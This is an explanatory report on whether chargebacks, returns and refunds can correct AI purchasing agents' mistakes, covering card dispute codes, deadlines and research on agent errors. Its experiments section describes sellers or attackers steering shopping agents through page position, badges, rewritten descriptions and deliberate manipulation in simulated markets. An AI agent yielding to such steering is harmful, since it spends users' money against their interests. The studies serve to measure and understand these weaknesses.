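# Chargebacks, returns and refunds as oversight for AI purchasing agents

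## How an AI agent buys something, and what correcting it afterwards means

A purchasing agent is an AI system that chooses and pays for goods or services on a user's behalf. The user says what she wants in ordinary language, and the agent searches shops, picks a product, enters the delivery and payment details and places the order. Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Google offer such agents. An agent provider is a company that runs one.

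AI agents sometimes buy the wrong thing, as people do, and commerce has long had ways to undo a purchase. Shops accept returns and refund them. Card networks take disputed payments back from merchants, which is called a chargeback. In many countries, the law also lets buyers cancel certain purchases within a set period without giving a reason. If these remedies worked well enough on agents' mistakes, users could correct those mistakes afterwards instead of checking every order in advance. It is much less clear whether the remedies work that well.

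Agent buying grew very fast in 2026, from almost nothing. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that among merchants using the company's fraud-prevention services, agent orders between 26 and 30 November were at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. The totals were still tiny. Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days of 2025, so the agents' share was very roughly 0.05%, given that the two figures come from different years. Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026) reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions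 for them. Refund desks and dispute departments have therefore dealt with only a small number of agents' mistakes.

### From instruction to delivery

Suppose a user asks her agent to buy a monitor that works with her laptop and costs at most $300. The agent buys a $280 model on final sale, which means the shop will not take it back. The monitor lacks the port her laptop needs.

Six parties were involved in this purchase: the user, the agent provider, the merchant, the acquirer, the card network and the issuer. The acquirer is the bank or processor that takes card payments for the merchant, the card network is a company such as Visa or Mastercard, and the issuer is the bank that gave the user her card.

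An agent can check out in two ways. It can use a commerce protocol, which is a shared technical format for connecting agents to a store's checkout, or it can click through the store's ordinary web pages and fill in the forms as a shopper would. Forter reported that 80% of agent orders on its network went through store pages in the week of 23 November 2026, up from 15% in early September, and the rest went through a protocol. Much of the increase probably came from Meta's agent Muse, which uses store pages, first appeared that September and placed over half of the agent orders in late November. When an order comes through its own pages, the merchant receives the product choice, an address and a payment, but does not learn that the buyer has a laptop with a particular port.

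The payment then goes through three stages: authorisation, clearing and settlement. Authorisation takes seconds. The merchant sends the amount and the card details, or a token that stands in for them, to the acquirer, which forwards them over the network to the issuer. The issuer checks that the card is valid, that the user has $280 of credit left and that the charge does not look like fraud. It then approves the payment and reserves $280 of her credit, but no money moves yet. Clearing usually follows once the merchant ships the goods. The merchant submits the final amount, and the network works out what each bank owes. In settlement, the issuer pays the acquirer through the network, and the acquirer pays the merchant, less fees, typically within a few days. The issuer bills the user on her next statement. The courier delivers the monitor on a separate schedule.

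Only the agent made a mistake in this sequence. The issuer checked the payment and found nothing wrong with it, and an authorisation request does not normally describe the goods. The merchant sold the product shown on its page. The case is therefore an agent error, meaning a purchase that departs from what the user asked for or plainly needed, though the seller did nothing wrong.

Undoing a purchase gets more expensive at each stage. Before clearing, the merchant can cancel the order and release the hold on the user's credit at almost no cost to anyone. After settlement, someone has to send the money back, and after delivery, someone has to ship the monitor back as well. The user will most likely discover the problem at this last stage, when she tries to plug the monitor in.

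### How much the user leaves to the agent

Users can give a purchasing agent different amounts of freedom, and the remedies matter more as the freedom grows.

At the cautious end, the user approves each purchase. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, works this way. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the selected card, then approves with a check such as a fingerprint scan. This might not have helped the monitor buyer. She would have seen a monitor priced under her ceiling. To notice the missing port, she would have had to open the specifications and compare them with her laptop's, which is most of the work she had handed over.

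Alternatively, the user sets limits and the agent buys within them. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reported that OpenAI expects its users to eventually delegate purchases within spending limits, categories or time periods. Limits cap the size of a mistake but do little to reduce how often mistakes happen. A rule of "monitors only, $300 at most" would have allowed the $280 monitor.

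An agent may also decide on its own what to order and when, constrained only by the card's credit limit. A household might let an agent keep its cupboards stocked this way. A person then first sees a purchase when the parcel or the card statement arrives, so any correction has to come after the purchase.

### Acting first and correcting later

A check before the purchase stops a bad order before any money leaves, but it requires the user's attention on every order, including all the good ones. Correction afterwards takes effort only when something has gone wrong, but it works only on purchases that someone can still reverse. The proposal examined here relies on correction afterwards. Refunds, returns and disputes already undo human mistakes at enormous scale, so perhaps agents could be allowed to buy without prior approval and have their mistakes corrected the same way.

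Researchers worked out the general idea for AI agents of all kinds before agents did much shopping. In 2023, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, recommended that users approve some actions in advance, such as large, irreversible financial transactions. It also warned that users may lack the context to understand what they are approving, and that they will review requests quickly and badly if there are many of them. For the remaining actions, it suggested a ledger that users can read later, and said that actions reviewed only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval.

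Shavit and colleagues give an example of a mistaken purchase that a refund could not correct. A user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get the money back. Shavit and colleagues point out that the model's developer, the company deploying it, the user and the airline could each have prevented this, so each can blame the others.

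A year later, in *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued much more directly for correcting actions afterwards. They said people often find it easier to judge an action's result than to judge the action in advance, for example when that means reading unfamiliar computer code. They called these "post-facto" and "pre-facto" validation, and proposed two tools to make post-facto validation safe. Undo reverses an action. Damage confinement covers actions that can't be undone, by restricting beforehand what the agent can access so that the worst case is tolerable. They gave a pizza delivered to the wrong address as an example of a tolerable risk, but thought a user might not want the agent dealing with her bank.

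They also built a working system for three kinds of action: requests to online services, changes to databases and changes to files. The system offers two ways to undo database changes. A language model can write a second command meant to reverse the first, though this may not work. Alternatively, the system can hold the whole transaction open until the user commits it or rolls it back, and the database guarantees that a rollback reverses the changes.

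This carries over to shopping only partly because, as Patil and colleagues point out, whether a system can undo something often depends on how much access it has. A program with full control of a database can restore yesterday's version, but a purchasing agent doesn't control the merchant's stock or bank account. Undoing a purchase means asking another party, which has its own interests and may refuse. In a card payment, the closest equivalent to holding a transaction open is the period between authorisation and clearing, which has usually ended by the time the parcel arrives.

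Judging a purchase by its result has a further limit, which the same paper acknowledges. Tasting a cake is a better test than checking its recipe, but for an audit report one might prefer to check the process. A monitor with the wrong port is like the cake, because the buyer finds the fault on trying to connect it. A monitor that works, but that the agent could have bought for $60 less elsewhere, is closer to the audit report, because the monitor itself looks fine.

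Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, brought the idea closest to commerce. Among the shared systems that they thought a world of agents would need, they listed "rollbacks", meaning ways to void or undo what an agent has done, and their opening example was an agent that malfunctions and makes incorrect financial transactions. They noted that parts of the machinery exist already, since banks void fraudulent transactions and US federal law lets consumers dispute fraudulent card charges. (The monitor purchase was not fraudulent, so neither example covers it as it stands.)

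Chan and colleagues raised two objections to their own proposal, and both apply to shops. The first is that merchants may resist, because they cannot predict demand without knowing how many orders will be reversed. The second is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. If reversal is easy, developers have less reason to build good checks and users have less reason to watch their agents, while whoever runs the reversal system pays for the resulting mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggested charging users who want the right to a rollback premiums, deductibles or co-payments, as insurers do. They left open whether rollbacks for agents would affect businesses differently from ordinary refund policies, and how people might abuse them.

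None of the three papers measured how often existing remedies would reverse an agent's wrong purchase. The industry had not settled how to apply those remedies either. In *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*, Kahn (2026) reported that June on a panel where Melissa Bridgeford, whose company makes shopping agents, said there was still no agreement on how to handle fraud, refunds and returns.

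### The correction chain

An agent error has to get through four steps before anyone undoes it. The user must notice it. Some remedy must cover it, whether a shop's return policy, a legal right or a card dispute. The user must then claim that remedy in time, and whoever decides the claim must uphold it. This gives a simple formula:

share corrected = noticed × eligible × claimed × upheld

Each factor is a share of the errors that passed the previous step. For example, "claimed" is the share of noticed and eligible errors for which the user makes a claim before the deadline.

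With invented values, purely to show the arithmetic, suppose that users notice 80% of errors, that a remedy covers 60% of those, that users claim half of what they could, and that 70% of claims succeed. Then

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.168,

or about 17%. Out of 1,000 errors, users notice 800, could do something about 480, make 240 claims and win 168. No single step in this example looks disastrous, and yet five errors in six stand. For the chain to correct 90% of errors, with all four factors equal, each would have to be above 97%.

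The formula also shows that adding ten percentage points helps most at the weakest step. In the example, raising "claimed" from 50% to 60% increases the result to about 20%, while raising "noticed" from 80% to 90% increases it only to about 19%. A generous refund policy also does little for users who never file a claim.

Any estimate that uses real numbers will have to account for two complications. First, the steps affect one another. A user who notices an error late may have missed the deadline, and a user who expects a refusal may not ask for a refund. Second, the factors may change when many errors happen at once. Shavit and colleagues described a company whose loan-approval chatbots fail 1% of the time, with a few staff to handle those cases, and asked what happens if all of the chatbots fail at once. Similarly, if one popular shopping agent misreads the same product listing for thousands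 of users, the merchant's refund desk could get all of their claims in the same week.

For a single purchase, each factor is either a yes or a no, and one no is enough to prevent a correction. The monitor buyer will almost certainly notice the mistake, because the cable will not fit. She will have trouble at the next step, because the sale was final and the merchant sent exactly what the agent ordered.

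## What purchasing agents get wrong, and whether the buyer notices

The correction chain starts with the user noticing an agent's error, and how often that happens depends heavily on which mistakes agents make. Users will see at once that a product has the wrong port, but they may never notice an inflated price.

### Five kinds of agent error

An agent misreads an instruction when the user states a requirement and the agent gets it wrong. For example, a man asks for running shoes in UK size 8 and the agent orders US size 8, which is a size too small. He finds out when he tries them on. Users usually notice misreadings on delivery, because they know what they asked for and can compare it with what arrived. But someone who asked for solvent-free paint may not notice that the agent bought the wrong kind, because he may never read the tin.

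The agent also has to fill gaps in its instructions, and it can do so badly. In the monitor example, the user left the agent to work out which port her laptop needed, and it chose a monitor with the wrong one. It also chose a product on final sale, which she had not ruled out. Unlike the wrong port, the final-sale condition is something she won't notice until she wants to return the monitor, when it is too late to choose differently.

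The agent could ask instead of guessing, but the user delegated the purchase partly to avoid such questions. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) examines when an agent should go ahead or check with the user first. In one set-up, the prompt tells the agent to complete the purchase and not to contact the user unless truly necessary. A second, cheaper model then reads only the user's stated concern and the product information. If that information does not justify the purchase, the system allows the agent at most to ask for confirmation.

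Seller content or an attacker can also steer an agent into picking a product because of its place on the page, a badge or a well-worded description, when another product would have suited the user better. The product that arrives works and matches its listing, so nothing looks wrong. The user would have to repeat the search herself to discover the error.

Exceeding a limit means spending more than the user allowed, or buying too many units. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which tests merchants' websites rather than agents, gives the example of an agent that has to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The resort's page lists a nightly rate, described as including a mandatory charge, but leaves out tax. Even after reading the whole page, the agent can't tell whether the stay fits the budget, and if it books anyway, the user may pay more than she allowed. She can see the overrun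 on her bill if she checks the total and remembers the limit, but she could easily miss an extra $15 on a $600 stay.

An agent may also place the same order twice, perhaps because the checkout page froze and it tried again. The buyer will probably notice two monitors and two charges of $280, but could more easily overlook a second box of cat food, especially in a household where several people place orders.

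### What agents choose in experiments

Researchers have measured steering more carefully than the other kinds of error. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in a mock shop that displays eight products in two rows of four, using real Amazon listings from eight categories, including staplers and washing machines. The agent receives a screenshot of the page and picks one product. The researchers randomly varied positions, prices, ratings and labels, so they could attribute shifts in the agents' choices to those changes rather than to the products themselves.

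Researchers first gave the agents simple instructions: stay within a budget, or choose a particular colour or brand. The newest models at the time made almost no mistakes. The researchers then removed the instructions and showed listings that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a rating 0.1 stars higher. GPT-4o missed a 1% discount more than a quarter of the time, while its successor GPT-4.1 missed a slight discount in about 9% of trials. Both models missed the small rating advantage more often, GPT-4o 72% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%. Claude Sonnet 4 missed it 29% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash never did. Choosing at random among eight listings would miss the better one 87.5% of the time. The agents made fewer mistakes when the differences in price or rating were larger.

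In the main experiment, the eight products differed from one another as they would in a real shop. To estimate how much each feature mattered, Allouah and colleagues gave every product a score, U, that depends on its position, labels, price, rating and number of reviews, plus a term for the product itself. The probability that the agent picks product j is then

P(j) = exp(U_j) / (exp(U_1) + … + exp(U_8)).

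For Claude Sonnet 4, a product in the top row could cost about 2.1 times as much as the same product in the bottom row and be equally likely to be selected. This follows from the score, where a place in the top row adds 1.224 and price contributes −1.623 × ln(price), so the two effects cancel at a price ratio of exp(1.224 / 1.623) ≈ 2.1. The ratio is about 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and 1.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

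This seems to conflict with the earlier test, in which GPT-4.1 usually found the slightly cheaper listing. The likely explanation is that those listings differed only in price. When an agent chooses among eight different products, none is obviously best, and position has more influence. The researchers also kept their price changes moderate, so the doubling is probably an extrapolation from the fitted equation.

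An "Overall Pick" badge also raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%. Telling the agent to ignore a product's position did little to reduce the effect of position. That effect persisted when the agent received a ranked list of product data instead of a web page, so buying through a commerce protocol would probably not remove it.

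Sellers can exploit this without lying. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, with instructions not to invent features. In three quarters of cases, the rewrite made no statistically significant difference to the product's market share. In the rest, the product gained between 9 and 24 percentage points.

Not all of this should count as agent error. The prompt asked for a good product for a typical person, with no particular requirements, and human shoppers also favour the top of a page. Allouah and colleagues did not run the same test on people, so their results can't show whether agents are worse. But a user who pays more for an identical item has lost money, and she can't tell by looking at what arrived.

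Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied a different situation, in which sellers' agents make offers to buyers' agents. Their simulated markets for restaurants and contractors had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. They scored each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer required and 0 otherwise. They set the value at twice the average price of the requested items. Suppose a dinner costs $20 on average, so its value is $40. A suitable dinner at $20 scores 20, and the same dinner at $26 scores 14. An $18 dinner at a restaurant without the outdoor seating that the customer required scores −18. The customer would notice the missing seating on arrival, but would notice the extra $6 only if she knew about the other offers.

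The agents often failed to compare offers. They accepted the first one they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time in some conditions. Even GPT-4.1, in the market where it did this least, took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total utility fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. But when the researchers gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total. Deliberate manipulation diverted many of the weaker models' payments and had much less effect on the strongest models.

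These experiments provide very little evidence about duplicate orders. The closest comes from Qwen3-14b, an open model that performed poorly throughout. Bansal and colleagues read through seven of its trials and found excessive purchasing with no evident criteria.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Researchers have since moved on to harder tasks, partly because finding a product that matches a description is no longer very hard. According to *AgenticShop* (2026), early benchmarks mostly tested whether agents could find and buy a product, while newer ones involve comparing several shops or making the most of discounts.

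*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested seven models on 662 tasks built from real Amazon products and reviews. Some of the shopper's requirements were in the request, others were in a profile the agent had to look up, and the rest were revealed only if the agent asked the right question. The agent could make up to 100 tool calls, such as searches, before choosing one product. The best model got 57.1% of the tasks right, and the models met visible requirements more often than hidden ones.

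That was in June, and newer models probably score higher. The pattern still suggests that agents now misread fewer plain instructions but often choose badly when instructions leave something out. Du and colleagues did not test the effects of page position or first offers, so their results don't show whether those effects have shrunk.

### Whether people notice, and whether they claim

Agents have not been shopping long enough to produce good data on how many of their mistakes people catch. Data on subscriptions are a useful substitute, because subscriptions also produce charges that nobody approves at the time. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses records from a large US card network to follow about 635,000 subscriptions to ten services.

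The method relies on card replacement. A subscription normally renews unless the subscriber cancels it, but when her card expires or she loses it, she typically has to enter new card details or the subscription ends. The share still subscribed fell by an average of 8 percentage points a month around card replacement, compared with 2 points in other months. There would be no reason for this difference if subscribers had been reviewing their subscriptions every month and could cancel easily. Grocery and petrol spending on the same accounts recovered almost completely after the replacement, which suggests that people had not just switched to other cards.

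Einav and colleagues then fitted a model in which a subscriber wants to cancel once the service is worth less to her than its price, but considers the matter in any given month only with probability λ. In the month after a card replacement, λ is 1, because she has to make a decision. In ordinary months, the average estimate of λ was 0.18, with a range from about 0.04 to 0.50 across the services. The chance that a subscriber has considered the matter at least once within n months is

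1 − (1 − λ)^n.

If a buyer has an 18% chance of looking at her charges in any given month (λ = 0.18), the chance that she has looked at least once is 33% after two months, 55% after four and 70% after six. A deadline that starts from the date of the charge could easily pass before she looks. According to this model, inattention increased the services' revenue from people who had already signed up by 87% on average.

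The data fit another explanation nearly as well, that subscribers are attentive every month but find cancelling too much trouble until a card replacement makes it easy. Einav and colleagues also modelled this and could not tell the two explanations apart, though they think inattention probably matters more. For agent errors, the two explanations imply failures at different steps of the correction chain. An inattentive user never notices the error, while a user put off by the effort notices it but doesn't claim.

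These figures are probably too pessimistic for a computer monitor, which is expensive and bulky. They seem more relevant to an agent that restocks household supplies or signs its user up for a service, because those charges are small, regular and easy to overlook.

In *FTC v. Amazon*, a US court considered whether offering refunds makes up for charges that people never agreed to. Amazon's app store offered free apps in which children could buy virtual items, such as a "boatload of doughnuts", with real money from a parent's account. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued in 2014. In April 2016, Judge John Coughenour held Amazon liable for billing account holders without their express informed consent.

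Under US law, a business practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Amazon argued that its customers had suffered no injury because it gave refunds liberally. The court said this argument "conflates complaints with the total universe of injury", as quoted by the FTC. It thought it reasonable to conclude that many customers never knew about the purchases, and people who don't know about a charge can't ask for it back. The court also counted the time customers spent seeking refunds as an injury. It didn't matter that each customer's loss was small, because small harm to many people can amount to substantial injury.

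Carrier Management (2016) reported that a judge found Amazon's stated policy of treating in-app purchases as "final and nonrefundable" had probably discouraged many customers from seeking refunds. The judge also noted that 1,573 customers had asked for refunds and not received them.

Amazon also argued that customers could have avoided the charges and that they preferred a seamless experience. The court answered that most customers did not know in-app purchases existed when Amazon introduced them, and that asking for consent first was compatible with a smooth purchase. The second answer counts against letting agents act first and correcting them later, at least where a simple question beforehand would prevent the mistake. However, unlike a purchasing agent's user, the parents had not asked anyone to buy anything, so the ruling does not settle whether an agent's mistaken purchase is unauthorised.

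A refund programme can return little of the money it covers. According to Fortune's *Judge Reaches Verdict on Amazon Purchases Made By Kids Without Parents’ Permission* (2016), the judge rejected the FTC's request for a $26.5 million lump sum and ordered Amazon to run a year-long reimbursement process. The process looked easy to use, since Amazon emailed eligible customers and they could apply entirely online until 28 May 2018 (FTC, 2017). More than $70 million in charges was potentially eligible. In its report for July 2017 to June 2018, the FTC (2018) recorded $3,672,665 in refunds from Amazon, about 5% of that sum.

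The true share is somewhat higher, because the programme started shortly before that reporting year. Some parents had presumably approved the purchases or were happy with them afterwards, and so would not have wanted a refund. Take-up is also usually low when people have to apply. The FTC says it generally receives claims from 5% to 20% of eligible people. When it had company records and posted cheques without requiring a claim, an average of 67% of recipients cashed them. This suggests that, for agent errors, refunds that start automatically could reach several times as many people as refunds that users have to request.

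### The errors that reach a refund desk

Duplicate orders and plainly wrong items are the errors most likely to lead to a refund request or a dispute, because the user sees them without looking and the sums are often large enough to justify the trouble. Overspending will lead to a claim when the excess is large or when an automatic check compares the total with the limit. Some badly filled gaps will be visible, like the port, and others will be hidden, like the final-sale condition.

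Steered purchases will rarely appear among complaints. A user who is mildly disappointed with one might return it, but she would probably say she had changed her mind, and the shop would record that as the reason. The mix of complaints can therefore look very different from the mix of errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes 1,000 errors, buying 100 wrong items and 900 overpriced ones, and that users notice 95% of the wrong items and 5% of the overpriced ones. Wrong items are then 10% of all errors but 68% of the errors users notice (95 of 140), and 855 overpriced purchases stand because nobody notices them.

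## How a card chargeback runs, and where an agent's mistake fits

Suppose the monitor buyer asks the shop for her $280 back, and the shop refuses because the sale was final. She can still ask the bank that issued her card to dispute the charge. Visa (2026) reported 106 million disputes worldwide in 2025, up 35% from 2019.

Her bank has to file the dispute under a reason code, the card network's category for a dispute, which determines what each side must prove and by when. Nearly all of the codes cover cases where either somebody used the card without permission or the merchant or its bank got something wrong, and neither happened here. The process still matters, because merchants sometimes give in and some mistakes that look like agent errors do fit a code.

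### From the claim to the ruling

The user tells her bank why she disputes the charge, and the bank picks the code. Only the issuing bank can start a chargeback, and Mastercard's *Dispute Resolution Cycle* allows one only when the transaction's circumstances meet the code's requirements. Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023) sorts the codes into four groups: fraud, authorisation problems, errors at the point of payment (such as duplicate charges), and cardholder disputes, which mostly concern the goods or services.

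Mastercard then puts the chargeback on hold and alerts the acquirer, so that the merchant can settle early. The merchant has 72 hours to do this, according to ServiceNow's *Chargeback in Mastercard transaction disputes*. Visa merchants can use Rapid Dispute Resolution, which refunds cardholders automatically under rules the merchant sets in advance. A cardholder probably has the best chance of a refund for an agent's error at this stage, because a merchant may prefer losing $280 to arguing about it. But Mastercard's system sends most of these alerts when the cardholder's bank creates a chargeback, so the bank normally needs a reason code first.

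If the merchant doesn't settle, the bank gives the cardholder a temporary credit while it pulls the funds back from the merchant, as CardPaymentOptions' *How to Fight Chargebacks* describes. Mastercard automatically credits the issuer and debits the acquirer, and the acquirer recovers the sum from the merchant, who also pays a fee. The merchant therefore loses the money before anyone has considered its side. A chargeback can also cover part of a payment, so a user whose agent overspent by $15 on a $600 hotel stay could in principle recover just the $15, if a reason code fitted.

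The merchant can accept the loss or contest it by sending evidence through the acquirer that the charge should stand. This is called representment, or "second presentment" at Mastercard. Mastercard accepts two grounds: the chargeback did not meet the requirements of its code, or the merchant has information that answers the cardholder's reason. The disputed sum then goes back to the acquirer. Chargebacks911's *Mastercard Chargeback Process* says the evidence can't exceed 18 pages, which might not leave room for an agent's full activity log.

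An issuer that finds the reply unconvincing can open pre-arbitration, a last exchange of arguments between the two banks. If they still disagree, the issuer can take the case to arbitration, where the network reads the file and decides who pays. Visa fraud disputes have fewer steps because the acquirer's first reply is already a pre-arbitration filing, which the issuer accepts or rejects.

Each stage has a deadline. RapidCents' *Visa Chargeback Reason Code 10.4* takes the filing limit for online fraud from Visa's April 2026 rules. Chargeflow, which sells chargeback software, gives Visa's limits for the later stages and the fee. For Mastercard, Chargebacks911's *Mastercard Chargeback Arbitration* gives the filing and pre-arbitration limits. Chargebacks911 also reports that merchants have 45 days to reply, and Mastercard's own guide gives the rest.

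| Stage | Visa | Mastercard |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer starts the dispute | 120 days from processing, for online fraud | Usually 120 days from the transaction |
| Merchant's side replies | Fraud: straight to pre-arbitration. Other disputes: the processor may set a short limit, such as 9 or 18 days at Adyen | 45 days |
| Pre-arbitration | 30 days to file, 30 to respond | 45 days to file, 30 to respond |
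| Arbitration | 10 days to file | 10 days for the acquirer to respond |
| Cost of a ruling | $600, plus any provider charges | Case filing fees and any technical violation fees |

If both banks use all their time, a Mastercard dispute takes at least 130 days (45 + 45 + 30 + 10) from the chargeback until the network can rule. The losing side then has another 45 days to appeal.

Few disputes over a cheap product are worth taking that far. If the losing bank pays Visa's $600 fee and there are no other costs, a bank that continues a $280 dispute instead of conceding gains $280 if it wins and loses an extra $600 if it doesn't. It needs a 68% chance of winning to break even (600 / 880). Most small cases presumably end earlier, when one side decides the money isn't worth the trouble.

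The 120-day filing limit matters more for agents' purchases, because the user may not be watching. In the subscription model from the previous section, 45% of buyers have not looked at their charges after four months. The 120 days can start later for some consumer disputes. Chargeflow mentions a limit of 540 days for certain delayed deliveries, such as pre-orders and travel, but that limit doesn't apply to fraud claims.

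### Claiming that somebody else made the purchase

For an online purchase, the fraud code is 10.4 at Visa and 4837 at Mastercard. The cardholder claims she did not authorise the transaction or take part in it. She has to prove very little, because it is hard to document not having bought something. The merchant has to connect the purchase to her, for example with login records, proof of delivery to her address, or messages she sent about the order.

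Some people make this claim by mistake. RapidCents cites a Visa survey in which 35% of cardholders said they had mistaken a legitimate transaction for fraud. Agents could make this confusion more common, because they may buy from shops their users have never heard of, and the card statement shows the shop's name.

Visa introduced a test called Compelling Evidence 3.0 in April 2023 to help merchants answer false fraud claims. Mastercard has a comparable programme called First-Party Trust. Visa's *Evolution of Compelling Evidence* (2023) explains that a 10.4 dispute is invalid if the evidence indicates that the cardholder "(or authorized person)" took part in the transaction. The next section covers the legal question of whether an AI agent could count as acting for the cardholder.

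The test compares the disputed purchase with older ones. Chargeflow's *Visa Compelling Evidence 3.0 Explained* (2022), which the company updated in November 2026, sets out the requirements:

- The merchant's side needs two earlier purchases on the same card, or on a token linked to it, that nobody reported as fraud.
- The network must have processed both more than 120 and no more than 365 days before the dispute.
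- At least two details must match across all three purchases. The options are the login, the full delivery address, the IP address (the internet address the order came from) and the device.
- At least one of the matching details must be the IP address or the device.

A matching login therefore passes this part of the test when paired with a matching IP address, but not when paired with only a matching delivery address. If the evidence meets every requirement, liability can shift to the issuer. Visa's *Compelling Evidence 3.0 Merchant Readiness* (2023) says that an acquirer can try this test only once per dispute, although it may resubmit for a different reason if the data fail validation.

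Many agents' orders won't match on the detail that Visa requires. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by a US law firm, describes orders that agents place through a programming interface or a browser with no visible window. These orders come from an IP address in a data centre, with no typing rhythm or screen activity. Suppose the monitor buyer ordered from the same shop twice last spring, on her laptop at home. The new order has the same delivery address, and the same login if the agent used her account. But the IP address and device are different, so the merchant fails the test, even though she did ask for a monitor. An agent that runs in the user's own browser would presumably cause fewer problems, because it shares her device and connection.

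Earlier orders by the same agent might supply a match, but most are too recent. For a dispute that Visa processes on 5 December 2026, the earlier purchases must date from before 7 August. Meta's agent Muse first appeared in September, so none of its orders can be old enough until the end of December. Even then, a matching IP address may prove little if the agent provider runs thousands of users' orders through the same servers.

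Visa has begun to adjust the test. For disputes from 24 October 2026, the login can be the user's login at an "Agentic Payment Provider", though the merchant still needs a matching IP address or device. The earlier purchases can also come from other merchants, which helps when an agent buys from a shop that is new to the user. At pre-arbitration, however, an acquirer may submit only data from transactions that it processed itself. Purchases processed elsewhere are more useful in the check before a dispute, for which Visa selects the earlier transactions. According to Chargeflow, Stripe's documentation on 29 November still required Stripe to have processed all of the earlier purchases.

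Merchants can also defend themselves with Visa Secure, which lets the issuer check the buyer's identity during checkout and can affect who is liable for fraud. According to Visa, it has also automatically qualified US transactions for Compelling Evidence 3.0 since October 2025. But FBT Gibbons points out that issuers tend to ask for extra proof when they see unusual device data. The agent can't receive proof such as a code sent by text message, so the purchase times out. Merchants that want agents' business therefore have a reason to avoid the check, but those that avoid it lose this defence as well.

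### Claiming that the merchant got something wrong

In a consumer dispute, the cardholder accepts that she made the purchase but complains about what followed. Mastercard groups most of these complaints under code 4853. Visa uses several codes, including 13.1 for goods that never arrived, 13.3 for goods that are defective or not as described, and 13.7 for goods the buyer cancelled or returned.

In the simplest case, the cardholder says the goods never arrived, and the merchant answers with tracking data. Under 13.3, the cardholder must explain how the goods differ from the seller's description, and she must normally have tried to return them first. Under 13.7, she must show that she cancelled or sent the goods back and got no refund. The merchant can answer that it disclosed a no-returns policy before she paid.

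A not-as-described dispute depends on whether the product matches the listing, not on what the user told her agent. *Dispute reason codes and defense requirements*, a reference list from the payment processor Adyen, shows the same approach at the US debit networks Accel and STAR, where the complaint is that goods were "not as described by your business".

### Where the five kinds of agent error fit

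Visa also has codes for a wrong amount (12.5) and a duplicate charge (12.6), and Mastercard puts both under 4834. All five kinds of agent error resemble problems that the codes cover, but the codes apply only when the merchant was at fault.

| Kind of error | Nearest code | A code fits if | No code fits if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction (US size 8 instead of UK size 8) | Not as described: Visa 13.3, Mastercard 4853 | The listing gave the wrong size | The shop sent the size the agent ordered |
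| Badly filled gap (monitor with the wrong port) | Not as described, or cancelled or returned: Visa 13.3 or 13.7, Mastercard 4853 | The listing named a port the monitor lacks, or the shop hid its no-returns terms | The listing and the terms were accurate and visible |
| Steered choice (a dearer or less suitable product) | Not as described: Visa 13.3, Mastercard 4853 | The seller's description was false | The description was true but persuasive |
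| Exceeded limit (hotel over budget) | Wrong amount: Visa 12.5, Mastercard 4834 | The merchant charged more than the agreed total | The agent agreed to a total above the user's limit |
| Duplicate order (two monitors) | Duplicate charge: Visa 12.6, Mastercard 4834 | The merchant charged twice for one order | The agent placed two orders |

The last column contains the true agent errors, in which the merchant delivered what the agent ordered. In the column before it, the merchant made the mistake, and a person shopping without an agent would have the same claim.

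Duplicate charges are the hardest to classify. If an agent retries a frozen checkout and the user sees two charges, the shop may have recorded one order and charged for it twice. That is a processing error, and the dispute is probably easy to win. Or the shop may have recorded two orders and sent two monitors, so each charge has its own order number and parcel. The user may not know which happened until the second monitor arrives.

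Mastercard has a further chargeback for an "unreasonable amount", available only in the European Economic Area, Gibraltar and the UK. It might help the hotel guest if her agent booked without knowing the final price, but it would not help a user whose agent saw a total of $615 and accepted it despite a $600 limit.

A dispute with no suitable reason code can sometimes go forward as a compliance case, which one bank files against another. But the loss must follow directly from a broken Mastercard rule, and a merchant that sends what was ordered at the agreed price hasn't broken one.

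Some categories in other payment systems come slightly closer. Adyen's list includes two codes from ACH, the US system for bank transfers and debits: R10, for a debit the customer never authorised, and R11, for one that did not follow the terms of her authorisation. A code for agent errors could similarly separate purchases nobody asked for from purchases that differ from what the user asked for. R11 would not cover the monitor, because it concerns what the customer agreed with the company that takes the money.

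The pay-later lender Affirm goes further and has a category called "Other" for disputes that match none of its standard reasons. But Adyen tells merchants to answer these disputes with the same evidence they would use to answer a claim that goods never arrived, and the monitor's seller would have that evidence. Adding a code would achieve little unless the network also changed what each side had to prove.

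### The monitor in both branches

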